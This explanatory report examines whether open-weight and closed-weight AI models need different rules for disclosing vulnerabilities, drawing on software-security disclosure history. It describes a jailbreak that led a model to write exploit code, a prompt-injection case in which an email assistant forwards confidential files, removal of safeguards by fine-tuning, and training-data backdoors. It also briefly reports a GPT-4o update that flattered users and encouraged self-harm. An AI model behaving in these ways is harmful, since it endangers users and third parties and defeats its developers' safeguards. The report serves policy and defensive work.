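# Should open-weight and closed-weight AI models have different rules for disclosing security vulnerabilities?

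## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model, and what does disclosing it mean?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a weakness in a product, whether they are its maker, the people who depend on it or the public. Software security has developed conventions for this over some thirty years, and most of them give the maker time to prepare a fix before the details become public. AI models need conventions too, because people keep finding ways to make them behave dangerously. Whether the same rules should apply to closed-weight and open-weight models is an open question. Developers keep closed-weight models on their own computers and offer access as a service. They publish open-weight models as files that anyone may download, and they cannot reach the copies already downloaded.

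On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt it that bypassed them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the finding and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. It then trained a new safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1.

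Someone who finds such a prompt in Fable 5 should obviously tell Anthropic, which runs the model and can protect against the prompt everywhere with one change. Suppose instead that the prompt works on Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone may download. (This is plausible, because Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration when Anthropic tested other models.) The finder could tell Moonshot AI, which could add a classifier to its own service, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would go on running it unchanged. It is therefore much less clear whom the finder should tell first, and what the finder should wait for before telling everyone else.

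### Weights and degrees of openness

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They determine how it turns a request into an answer, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release more exactly, as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model works on), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

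The same paper defines a closed model as something that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may contain one or more language models, with other steps before and after. A finder who gets a dangerous answer from a closed service therefore often cannot tell whether the model failed or a classifier around it did. With downloaded weights, the finder knows the fault lies in the model, because there are no other components unless the finder added them.

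There are several degrees of openness between a model that nobody outside the company can access and one that is public in every part. The table follows the scale that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adapted from earlier work.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
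| Access for software | Send requests from their own programs | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Access for fine-tuning | Train the model further for their own needs, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study and rerun the training as well, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM |
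| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it for any purpose | Ai2's OLMo |

People usually call the first four rows closed. The important step for disclosure is between the fourth and fifth rows, where the weights leave the developer's control.

A model can also move down the table over time. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened a service to more users, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, gives this as an example of staged release. If a partner reported a flaw in the first stage, the model was still closed, and Z.AI could retrain it before anyone else had a copy. A model cannot move back up the table, because a developer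 cannot close a model once its weights are public.

Journalists and companies often call all downloadable models "open source", but most are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. As *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises it, a system qualifies only if its weights, its code and either its training data or sufficiently detailed information about that data all come under open-source licences. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because Meta restricts their use and withholds the training code. OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is one of the few that exceed the definition's requirements, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists it as fully open source because Ai2 also releases the training data. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel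 (2025) argue that the weights still matter most for governance, because access to them lets someone repurpose a model. The training data would help someone who finds a flaw explain it, but publishing or withholding that data doesn't change the copies already in circulation.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

"Vulnerability" has a settled meaning in software security. The standard catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. An attacker might read what should be secret, change what should stay fixed, or stop the component from working. The Amazon finding fits this definition badly. The model gave its own user an answer that Anthropic had meant it to withhold, but nobody read another user's data or altered Anthropic's systems, and the service kept running until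 Anthropic switched it off.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" to cover problems that "vulnerability" leaves out. Their first reason is that many serious complaints about AI involve no break-in. They imagine a model certified as free of demographic bias that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people in that group need to know, and the developer should have a chance to correct the bias, but there is no attacker and no CVE entry would follow. Their second reason is that some errors are expected in a statistical system. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of such reports may change only the training data. A report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. It is usually clear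 whether an exploit worked on ordinary software, but with a model somebody has to decide how much bad behaviour is too much.

They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and build a reporting process on that definition. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document stating what the model is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the developer does not plan to fix. A finder submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced, and argues that the outputs contradict the card. The developer checks first that the samples support the claim and then that the behaviour falls within the card's terms. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask for the developer's own data if the dispute is about whether the samples are representative.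 Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, an automated system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, since a fault that disappears from one version may return in another.

The proposal defines a flaw as a departure from the card, so fewer behaviours count as flaws when a developer promises less in the card. This weakness is particularly relevant to open-weight models. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge it. They contrast Meta's long card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model that the French company Mistral released as a base for others to build on, and accept that the same behaviour may be reportable in one model but not the other. They partly address this with a clause that brings a use within the card's scope once enough people have adopted it, regardless of what the developer first intended.

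*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI flaws, avoids much of the difficulty by using a wider definition. It defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, a behaviour can count as a flaw even if the model card says little. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm, while an incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The form sorts reports along these lines, with questions near the start about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a person with bad intent could use it. The Amazon prompt was a vulnerability when its finders wrote it down. If a criminal had used it to break into a company's network, that would have been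 an incident as well.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few. Anthropic adds a lower grade, the minor jailbreak. Its classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets answers to some of those requests but not to dangerous ones.

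Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in this lowest grade, although the US administration had treated it as grounds for export controls. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report on the finding, told *The Atlantic* that it showed "the model working as intended". In the same passage, quoted by Willison (2026), she explains that the model had refused to review some insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. The three judged roughly the same behaviour differently because a jailbreak is a breach of somebody's policy, and Anthropic had not yet said publicly exactly what its classifiers should block. It did so shortly afterwards in a longer account of the safeguards, which sorts security work into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and adds that Anthropic does not count some tricks people call jailbreaks, such as getting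 the model to reveal its standing instructions. Deciding what counts as a jailbreak is harder still for an open-weight model, because a security firm that downloads one may want the behaviour that the developer trained it to refuse.

### Who is attacking whom

The wide definition of a flaw also covers two quite different situations. In a misuse flaw, the person running the model gets help that the developer meant it to refuse. For example, someone gets instructions for making a chemical weapon by wording the request in an unusual way. In a third-party attack flaw, an outsider harms the person or organisation running the model. Suppose a company gives its AI assistant access to staff email. A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it while summarising the inbox and forwards confidential files to the stranger. Security researchers call this technique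 prompt injection. Cattell and colleagues point out that it may be no problem in a basic chatbot but a serious one in a system that can open mail or calendars.

The user is the attacker in the first example and the victim in the second. The same weakness can be used in both ways, since wording that defeats a model's refusals might come from the user or from a web page the model is reading for the user. The two terms therefore describe how a weakness is used more than the weakness itself, and a careful reporter would specify which use they mean. Microsoft's bounty programme already relied on a similar distinction by 2024. According to Cattell and colleagues, it excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users.

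### Three things called disclosure

"Disclosure" also has several meanings. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, uses it for reporting a vulnerability, coordinating the response and publishing the result. It distinguishes the finder from the vendor who made the product and the deployer who has to install a fix. For AI models, it helps to distinguish three acts, because different rules govern each.

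In the first, a finder tells the developer. The rules for doing so are mostly contractual. Anyone who uses a closed model has accepted the developer's usage policy, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that probing a model for harmful answers violates such policies. A safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, may not clearly apply, because many developers exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that offer it. A finder who has downloaded a model's weights does not need an account that the developer could close. The licence still binds the finder, though Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can often enforce one.

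In the second kind of disclosure, a finder tells the public. Finders who join a developer's bounty programme for eliciting dangerous biological or chemical answers have usually signed a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic cover all findings and set no end date for confidentiality. Outside such agreements, convention is the main restraint on publishing. Researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT output parts of its training data told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, a customary embargo in software, while others post their jailbreaks on social media the same day.

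In the third, a developer tells its users, a government or both. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice require certain providers to report serious incidents, and Tse and colleagues note that the code applies to providers of openly licensed models whose capabilities pose systemic risk. A flaw that has not yet hurt anyone does not necessarily count as an incident. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic voluntarily went further, promising to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in an early study of machine-learning vulnerabilities that disclosures inform users and security managers as well as vendors.

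### The policy question

Suppose a finder discovers the same flaw in two models of similar ability, one with downloadable weights and one without. Should the finder have to tell different people first, observe a different embargo or publish a different amount of detail about the open-weight model? Should its developer owe users and governments a different kind of notice? In this report, "rules" means contracts and conventions as well as law, and the answer may differ between misuse flaws and third-party attack flaws. If the rules should differ, a further question is whether openness itself is the reason or a proxy for something else, such as whether anyone can still deliver a fix to the people running the model.

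## How did software security decide when a flaw may be published?

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread through the research computers that made up much of the early internet. Days later a confidential memo urged the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, to create a team that would work around the clock and give everyone a single point of contact. Communications of the ACM dates the resulting Computer Emergency Response Team to November 14. DARPA (1988) said that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many kinds of computer. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, would therefore maintain a network of experts, companies and officials, and help them find and repair vulnerabilities.

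### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

In its early years CERT/CC shared the details of a vulnerability with vendors but told the public little. A typical advisory named the affected program and listed the vendors that had a patch, but didn't describe the flaw. This annoyed many of the people who had to protect computers. In 1994 a subscriber to Bugtraq, a mailing list for open discussion of security holes, pointed out that many bugs came from old Berkeley Unix code that several vendors had copied, so people running a version that CERT/CC hadn't listed could not tell whether they were at risk. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, quoted the complaint and agreed with it. Vixie (1994) replied in defence of CERT/CC, saying that attackers had usually been using a hole for some time before anyone reported it, and that CERT/CC did a service by telling vendors before everybody else found out.

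The Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 and became the main home of full disclosure, the practice of publishing all the details of a flaw at once. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended the practice and argued that reporting flaws privately to the vendor had two faults. It assumed that the honest finder was the first, when attackers often had an exploit months or years earlier. Exploits also kept appearing between the report and the patch, because someone had leaked the details or found the same bug. Rauch also argued that publication taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistake, such as buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data than it has set aside room for. That was too optimistic, since one of the most damaging worms of 2001 exploited a buffer overrun. The two camps were closer in practice than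 their arguments suggested, because Bugtraq encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting.

CERT/CC moved towards its critics' position the following year. From October 9, 2000, it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported at the time that it still refused to publish exploits, so the public would learn what was wrong without getting a working attack. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45 days and explains that staying quiet until a patch exists would not work, because if nobody reliable publishes, finders often feel they have to release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

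The argument intensified again in 2001, when the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software. Critics blamed the security company eEye, which had published a detailed advisory about the flaw. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, answered that the worm used a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye described, and that it was based on an earlier worm, which had exploited a flaw whose details nobody had published. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, argued that Code Red and four other recent worms had all used flaws for which step-by-step instructions were public, and that some had even copied the published code and file names. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Levy moderated Bugtraq and Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre.

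Culp also notes that vendors had released patches for these flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. Publishing the details had not frightened users into patching, despite the hopes of full disclosure's supporters. The rule Culp preferred, under which finders wait for the patch and then publish without an exploit, would also have left the same computers unpatched.

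By 2010 most researchers told the vendor first, a practice called "responsible disclosure", and the remaining dispute was over how long to wait before publishing. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) called for deadlines. According to iTnews, it proposed 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software, and in 2013 Google engineers proposed seven days for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In the same month as Google's post, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) introduced a new name, which lasted. Microsoft hoped to get past what it called an "endless debate" by dropping the word "responsible", which implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible.

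Google's research team Project Zero then made 90 days the best-known deadline. It has changed the surrounding terms several times, mostly to get fixes to users faster. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the vendor finished early, which gave users time to install the patch. The team reported then that vendors were meeting the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it sent them, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. In 2021 it switched to its *90+30 policy*, which gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users 30 more to install it. Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published anyway, unless the vendor promised one within two more weeks.

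### One disclosure from report to installation

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made photo causes a phone's image decoder to write outside its own memory, letting the sender run code on the phone. The stages that follow are fairly standard. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* adapts them from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111.

The researcher first reports the flaw to the phone's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maker is hard to reach. A useful report lets someone else reproduce the problem. For example, *Security bugs*, the guide to reporting flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), calls for the affected versions, a description, the conditions under which the fault occurs and a reproducer, which is a way to trigger the fault and confirm that it happened. This step assumes that there is a maker, that the researcher can identify it and that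 it will answer. If the maker doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on the product, reminds the maker, and publishes, as *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.

The maker's security team then checks the report and decides how urgent it is, a step called triage. They run the reproducer, and if nothing happens, they will probably close the case. The kernel developers hold that a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so isn't a security bug. They also ask whether the bug gives an attacker something that a correctly configured system should have denied. Triage therefore assumes that the fault occurs reliably and that the reporter and the maker agree on what the product should prevent.

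Next the flaw gets an identifier in the CVE catalogue, so that the maker, its customers and the companies that write scanning tools know they are discussing the same flaw. Many large makers assign identifiers for their own products. CERT/CC assigns one when no affected maker can or will, or when several makers share the flaw and it is unclear which of them should. An identifier is useful only if people can tell which products and versions it applies to.

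Somebody also gives the flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the scorer answers eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the victim has to do something. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Each answer has a fixed number. If the malicious photo arrives over the internet, works reliably, needs no account, takes effect when the owner opens it and gives the attacker full control of the component, the calculation is:

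- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84
- Score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which the system rounds up to 8.8, or "high"

If the phone decoded the photo without the owner opening it, the 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score would rise to 9.8, or "critical". A flaw that causes none of the three kinds of damage scores zero, however easy it is to exploit.

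The maker now writes a fix, tests it and releases it with an advisory that tells users which versions are affected and what to install. This works only if engineers can find the faulty code and change it without breaking the rest of the decoder. Culp argued that the advisory needn't explain how the attack works, because users can protect themselves without knowing that, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

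Finally, users have to install the fix, and finders and makers can see this step least well. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) is a public log of the team's reports, and on November 3, 2026 it listed 57 reports from that year as closed. Makers had taken 90 days or less in 54 of these cases. Another six reports had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them for flaws in Google's own Pixel phones and Android system. But for 46 of the 57 closed reports, the log lists the date when the first user's device was protected as "unknown". The developers of the font library FreeType fixed one flaw on the day they received the report, but the log has no date for the first protected device. FreeType is a component, so its fix helps nobody until the makers of phones and operating systems include it in their own updates.

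Willis (2025) introduced the log partly to shorten this delay. Project Zero now announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw in a product, without describing the flaw, so that companies using the product know a fix is coming.

### Open-source software

Attackers have to reverse-engineer a closed-source company's patch to discover what changed, whereas open-source developers publish the changed lines. Levy noted in 2001 that this made it hard to include open-source developers in any scheme that kept the details of a flaw within a closed group. Many organisations also distribute the same open-source code. Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and others each package the Linux kernel and have to build and test their own updates.

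Linux distributors share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list with a short time limit. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for this list, linux-distros, whose members represent 20 distributors, including Amazon and Microsoft. A finder should usually tell the program's own developers first and get a fix from them, then tell the list and propose a publication date. That date must be within 14 days, preferably less than seven. Members may use the information only to prepare the fix. They may not pass it to their customers or release the fix early, even without explaining it. On the agreed day, the finder must post enough detail on a public list, oss-security, for non-members to fix their own copies. The finder may hold back a working exploit for up to 30 more days.

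To join the list, a distributor must have users outside its own organisation, help with the list's work, and have spent at least a year releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. The last condition makes sense because a distributor that is slow to release fixes gains little from advance notice, and every additional member could leak the flaw.

The founder of the list, who writes as Solar Designer (2012), argued that the short limit spares distributors that are ready early from holding back their updates while others catch up, gets fixes to users sooner, and leaves less time for a leak, an accidental release or a second discovery. But the limit also leads some people to avoid the list. Solar Designer (2023) quoted a security engineer at SUSE, a former member, who complained that finders worked around the 14-day limit by telling distributors privately and notifying the list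 only at the end.

The kernel's own security team starts its embargo only when a fix exists, and the embargo may then last seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The linux-distros list starts a 14-day countdown at the first message, even if nobody has written a fix. The kernel team therefore asks finders not to contact the list until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

Under the linux-distros mailing list's policy, a flaw generally counts as public once its fix is in a public code repository. Exceptions include kernel changes that don't look like security fixes, when there is a reason not to draw attention to them.

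This procedure is considerably different, but it follows the same principle as CERT/CC's 45 days, which is to tell the people who can produce and deliver a fix, give them a limited time, and then tell everyone. The time is shorter because visible fixes and a long list of recipients make secrets harder to keep. It also covers less work, since the fix usually exists before the distributors hear of the flaw. Project Zero gives Apple and Microsoft the same 90 days as FreeType and the Linux kernel, and CERT/CC's policy doesn't distinguish open from closed source. The software precedent therefore offers little support for a separate rule based on openness itself, but it does support adjusting the rule to who has to act and how long the flaw is likely to stay secret.

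### AI-driven bug finding since 2025

AI has shortened the time anyone can keep a flaw secret. AI companies were among the first to need a policy on disclosing flaws, because their models were finding them in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced in June that the company would leave its disclosure timelines open-ended by default, because it expected its models to find more bugs and more complicated ones, which might take maintainers longer to repair properly. The September version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), states: "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." After a human engineer has checked a finding, OpenAI reports it privately and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maintainer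 is unresponsive or hasn't acted with proper diligence, or the public interest requires it. This policy gives maintainers a lot of flexibility, but users of a flawed program have no date by which they can count on being told.

Maintainers were soon overwhelmed, but many still concluded that embargoes should be shorter. On April 28, 2026, Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked the oss-security list whether embargoes still made sense for bugs that researchers had found with a large language model (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could find such a bug just as easily. Secret flaws could also leak, because developers were using public AI services to write fixes for them, and the operators of those services might train later models on what the developers had typed.

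The most forceful reply came from Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux developer, who wrote, "Embargoes now play against security". Tarreau argued that each day of waiting leaves users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem, and that an attacker doesn't need the best model because running a small one several times is enough. Tarreau had already stopped using embargoes in many cases and released fixes at once with little explanation. Greg Kroah-Hartman, in a later reply, quoted a participant who objected that people who build on the software can miss a security fix that isn't labeled as one.

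Dahlman (2026) thought that the cost of finding a bug mattered. Anyone can probably find a bug that was found with a small model on a desktop computer, but they may not be able to find one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Dahlman also doubted that ending embargoes would help maintainers, because AI had made flaws much easier to find than to fix, and treating every report as a public emergency would interrupt the people writing the fixes.

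In a follow-up, Stanley wrote that coordinators at projects that allowed embargoes of up to 90 days had too many secret reports to manage. They were accidentally breaking embargoes before distributors had received enough warning. Making reports public on arrival would at least let more people help. However, colleagues had told Stanley that new information took about six months to get into a public model, longer than any of the embargoes. Stanley settled for avoiding unnecessary embargoes.

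The kernel developers went further in May with a new rule, which Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* dates to Linux 7.1. Anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, because in the security team's experience several researchers report such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. But the finder should withhold the reproducer and give it to maintainers privately if they ask. The rule thus separates disclosing a flaw from disclosing how to exploit it, much as CERT/CC did in 2000. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that the maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to be reaching similar conclusions. Tarreau wrote the kernel's new text, so it isn't independent support for Tarreau's argument. It also gives no figures for how often researchers report the same bug.

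In November 2026, two organisations that find many bugs themselves announced that they would shorten their disclosure deadlines in stages. Project Zero did so in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), and Anthropic followed three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The table shows the terms as of early December 2026.

| Who sets the terms | When the clock starts | Time before publication | Changes and exceptions |
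|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First report | 45 days, with or without a patch | Shorter if attackers are exploiting the flaw, longer if a technical standard has to change |
| Project Zero | Report to the maker | 90 days, with or without a patch | 60 days from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic | Report to the maker | 90 days | From January 1, 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest; seven days if attackers are exploiting the flaw |
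| OpenAI | No clock | No fixed time | Usually publishes with the maker's consent |
| linux-distros | First message to the list | At most 14 days | Under seven preferred |
| Linux kernel | When a fix is ready | At most seven days | 14 in exceptional cases; none for bugs that are already public, including those found with AI |

Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers may be finding the same ones. The team also no longer gives users 30 days to install a patch before explaining the flaw. Attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the explanation protects nobody and may give users a false sense of safety. If this is right, closed-source software has lost much of its advantage over open source, because its patches now reveal the flaws they fix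 nearly as quickly as open-source patches do.

Anthropic gives the same reasons. The older norms were based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two finders rarely discovered the same bug, and it thinks neither is still true. But the two organisations disagree about severity. Anthropic allows less time for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much harm a flaw does but not how likely an attacker is to find it.

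The evidence of rediscovery favours short deadlines over OpenAI's open-ended approach, but OpenAI was right that maintainers would struggle. Anthropic admits that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, which was past its own deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The makers Project Zero consulted warned that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss, so the team is shortening its deadline gradually.

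### Assumptions that model weights may break

Under all the fixed deadlines, finders can publish a flaw when time runs out, even if it hasn't been fixed. The deadlines are based on the assumption that a fix is possible and that a deadline will speed it up. When that has been doubtful, finders have mostly allowed more time. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and Anthropic negotiates a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

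More of this process is uncertain when the flaw is in an open-weight model. The finder can usually identify the original developer, but other people may have altered the weights and released derivative models under new names. Users of those models, like the Unix administrators of 1994, can't tell whether a flaw in somebody else's version is also in theirs. The fault is also harder to reproduce, because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, and the kernel's all-or-nothing test doesn't account for that. If the fault is that the model explains how to make a chemical weapon, its CVSS score could well be zero, because the computer running the model is unharmed.

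The developer may also be unable to repair a model as cleanly as an engineer repairs an image decoder, where the fault lies in a few identifiable lines. Even a perfect repair protects only the copies that people replace. A phone's owner has good reason to install an update, but someone who uses a downloaded model to write attack code has good reason to keep the version that complies. A company whose AI assistant can be tricked by a stranger's email does want the repaired model, and needs someone to tell it that the new version exists.

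## Which flaws can still be fixed after a model is released?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That August it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people have since downloaded it over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. If testers found the same behaviour in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

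### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a closed-weight model can respond to a flaw in several ways. It can train the model further to refuse requests that exploit the flaw, or add a safety classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. It can also ban the accounts of people who exploit the flaw, since every request passes through servers it controls. If nothing else works, it can withdraw the model. These measures reach every user at once, including those who would rather keep the old version.

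The developer of an open-weight model can publish new weights but cannot make people switch to them. It can release a classifier alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially disable it. It can also ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove the old version. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined misuser can get the weights from somebody who saved them or uploaded them elsewhere.

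Even users who want the new weights may not get them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that software has app stores, package managers and automatic updates, but downloaded models have no established channel for delivering repairs. A model may run on a computer with no internet connection, so its users may never hear of a new version. Users who have fine-tuned their copy lose their changes if they switch to the new weights, and have to repeat the training.

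People who misuse a model have no reason to switch to a version that refuses harmful requests. A software patch usually protects whoever installs it, and each installation leaves attackers with fewer targets. But the victim of a jailbreak may never have used the model, so, as Zingg and colleagues point out, the public is no safer when honest users install the version that refuses.

A closed developer loses these advantages if its weights are stolen. The thief could strip out the safeguards, just as with an open-weight model, and the stolen model might be more capable than open-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

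After release, a repair works only if someone can make it and the person running a copy of the model wants it. The table shows how both conditions apply to six kinds of finding.

| Finding | Who can fix it in a closed-weight model | Who can fix it in an open-weight model | Does the person holding a copy want the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in software that loads or serves the model | The developer or host, on its own servers | The maintainers of the software, with an ordinary patch | Yes |
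| Prompt injection against an agent | The developer, partly; the deployer, by limiting what the agent may do | The deployer, in the same way; the developer, partly, in new weights | Yes |
| Jailbreak | The developer, partly | A host, on its own service; the developer, partly, in new weights | Many deployers do, but misusers don't |
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | The developer, by screening or closing its fine-tuning service | Nobody, once the weights are public | Not if they removed the safeguards on purpose |
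| Hidden backdoor in the weights | The developer, by retraining or going back to a clean version | The developer, in new weights; users, by changing to another model | Yes, unless they planted it |
| Unexpected dangerous capability | The developer, by restricting access or withdrawing the model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; a host can restrict its own service | Usually not, since the capability is useful to them |

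### Software bugs, prompt injection and backdoors

Bugs in the software that loads a model's weights, feeds it requests and returns its answers can still be fixed after the model is released. In 2025, for example, the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, disclosed a flaw that let a malicious weights file run its own code on the computer that opened it, even with the setting meant to prevent this. They had already fixed the flaw in a new version of the library. Zingg and colleagues accept that the usual security benefits of open-source software apply to the code around a model, because outsiders can read it. They add that some models on Hugging Face come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers could find and flag.

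Whether a model's weights are open hardly matters when the bug is in the software that runs it. The developer of a closed model patches its own servers, and someone running a downloaded model updates the library and keeps the same weights. Software security's existing disclosure rules, including a deadline, should work well here because maintainers can fix the fault and users want them to.

Prompt injection is harder to fix in both open-weight and closed-weight models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate of these attacks was falling slightly, but attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. One project that invited the public to attack models collected over 60,000 successful attempts. Developers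 can train a model to resist known attacks, but it may not resist new ones.

The deployer often has a better remedy. The company whose assistant forwarded confidential files after reading a stranger's email could require an employee's approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company. The hidden instructions would then do much less damage even if the model followed them. This works whether the model is open or closed. A company that runs an open-weight model can also fine-tune it or put its own filter in front of it without waiting for the developer, but someone has to tell the company about the flaw first.

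A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. A coding assistant might write secure programs unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a weakness that an attacker can use. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker might therefore succeed by posting text where developers collect it, without access to the developers' computers.

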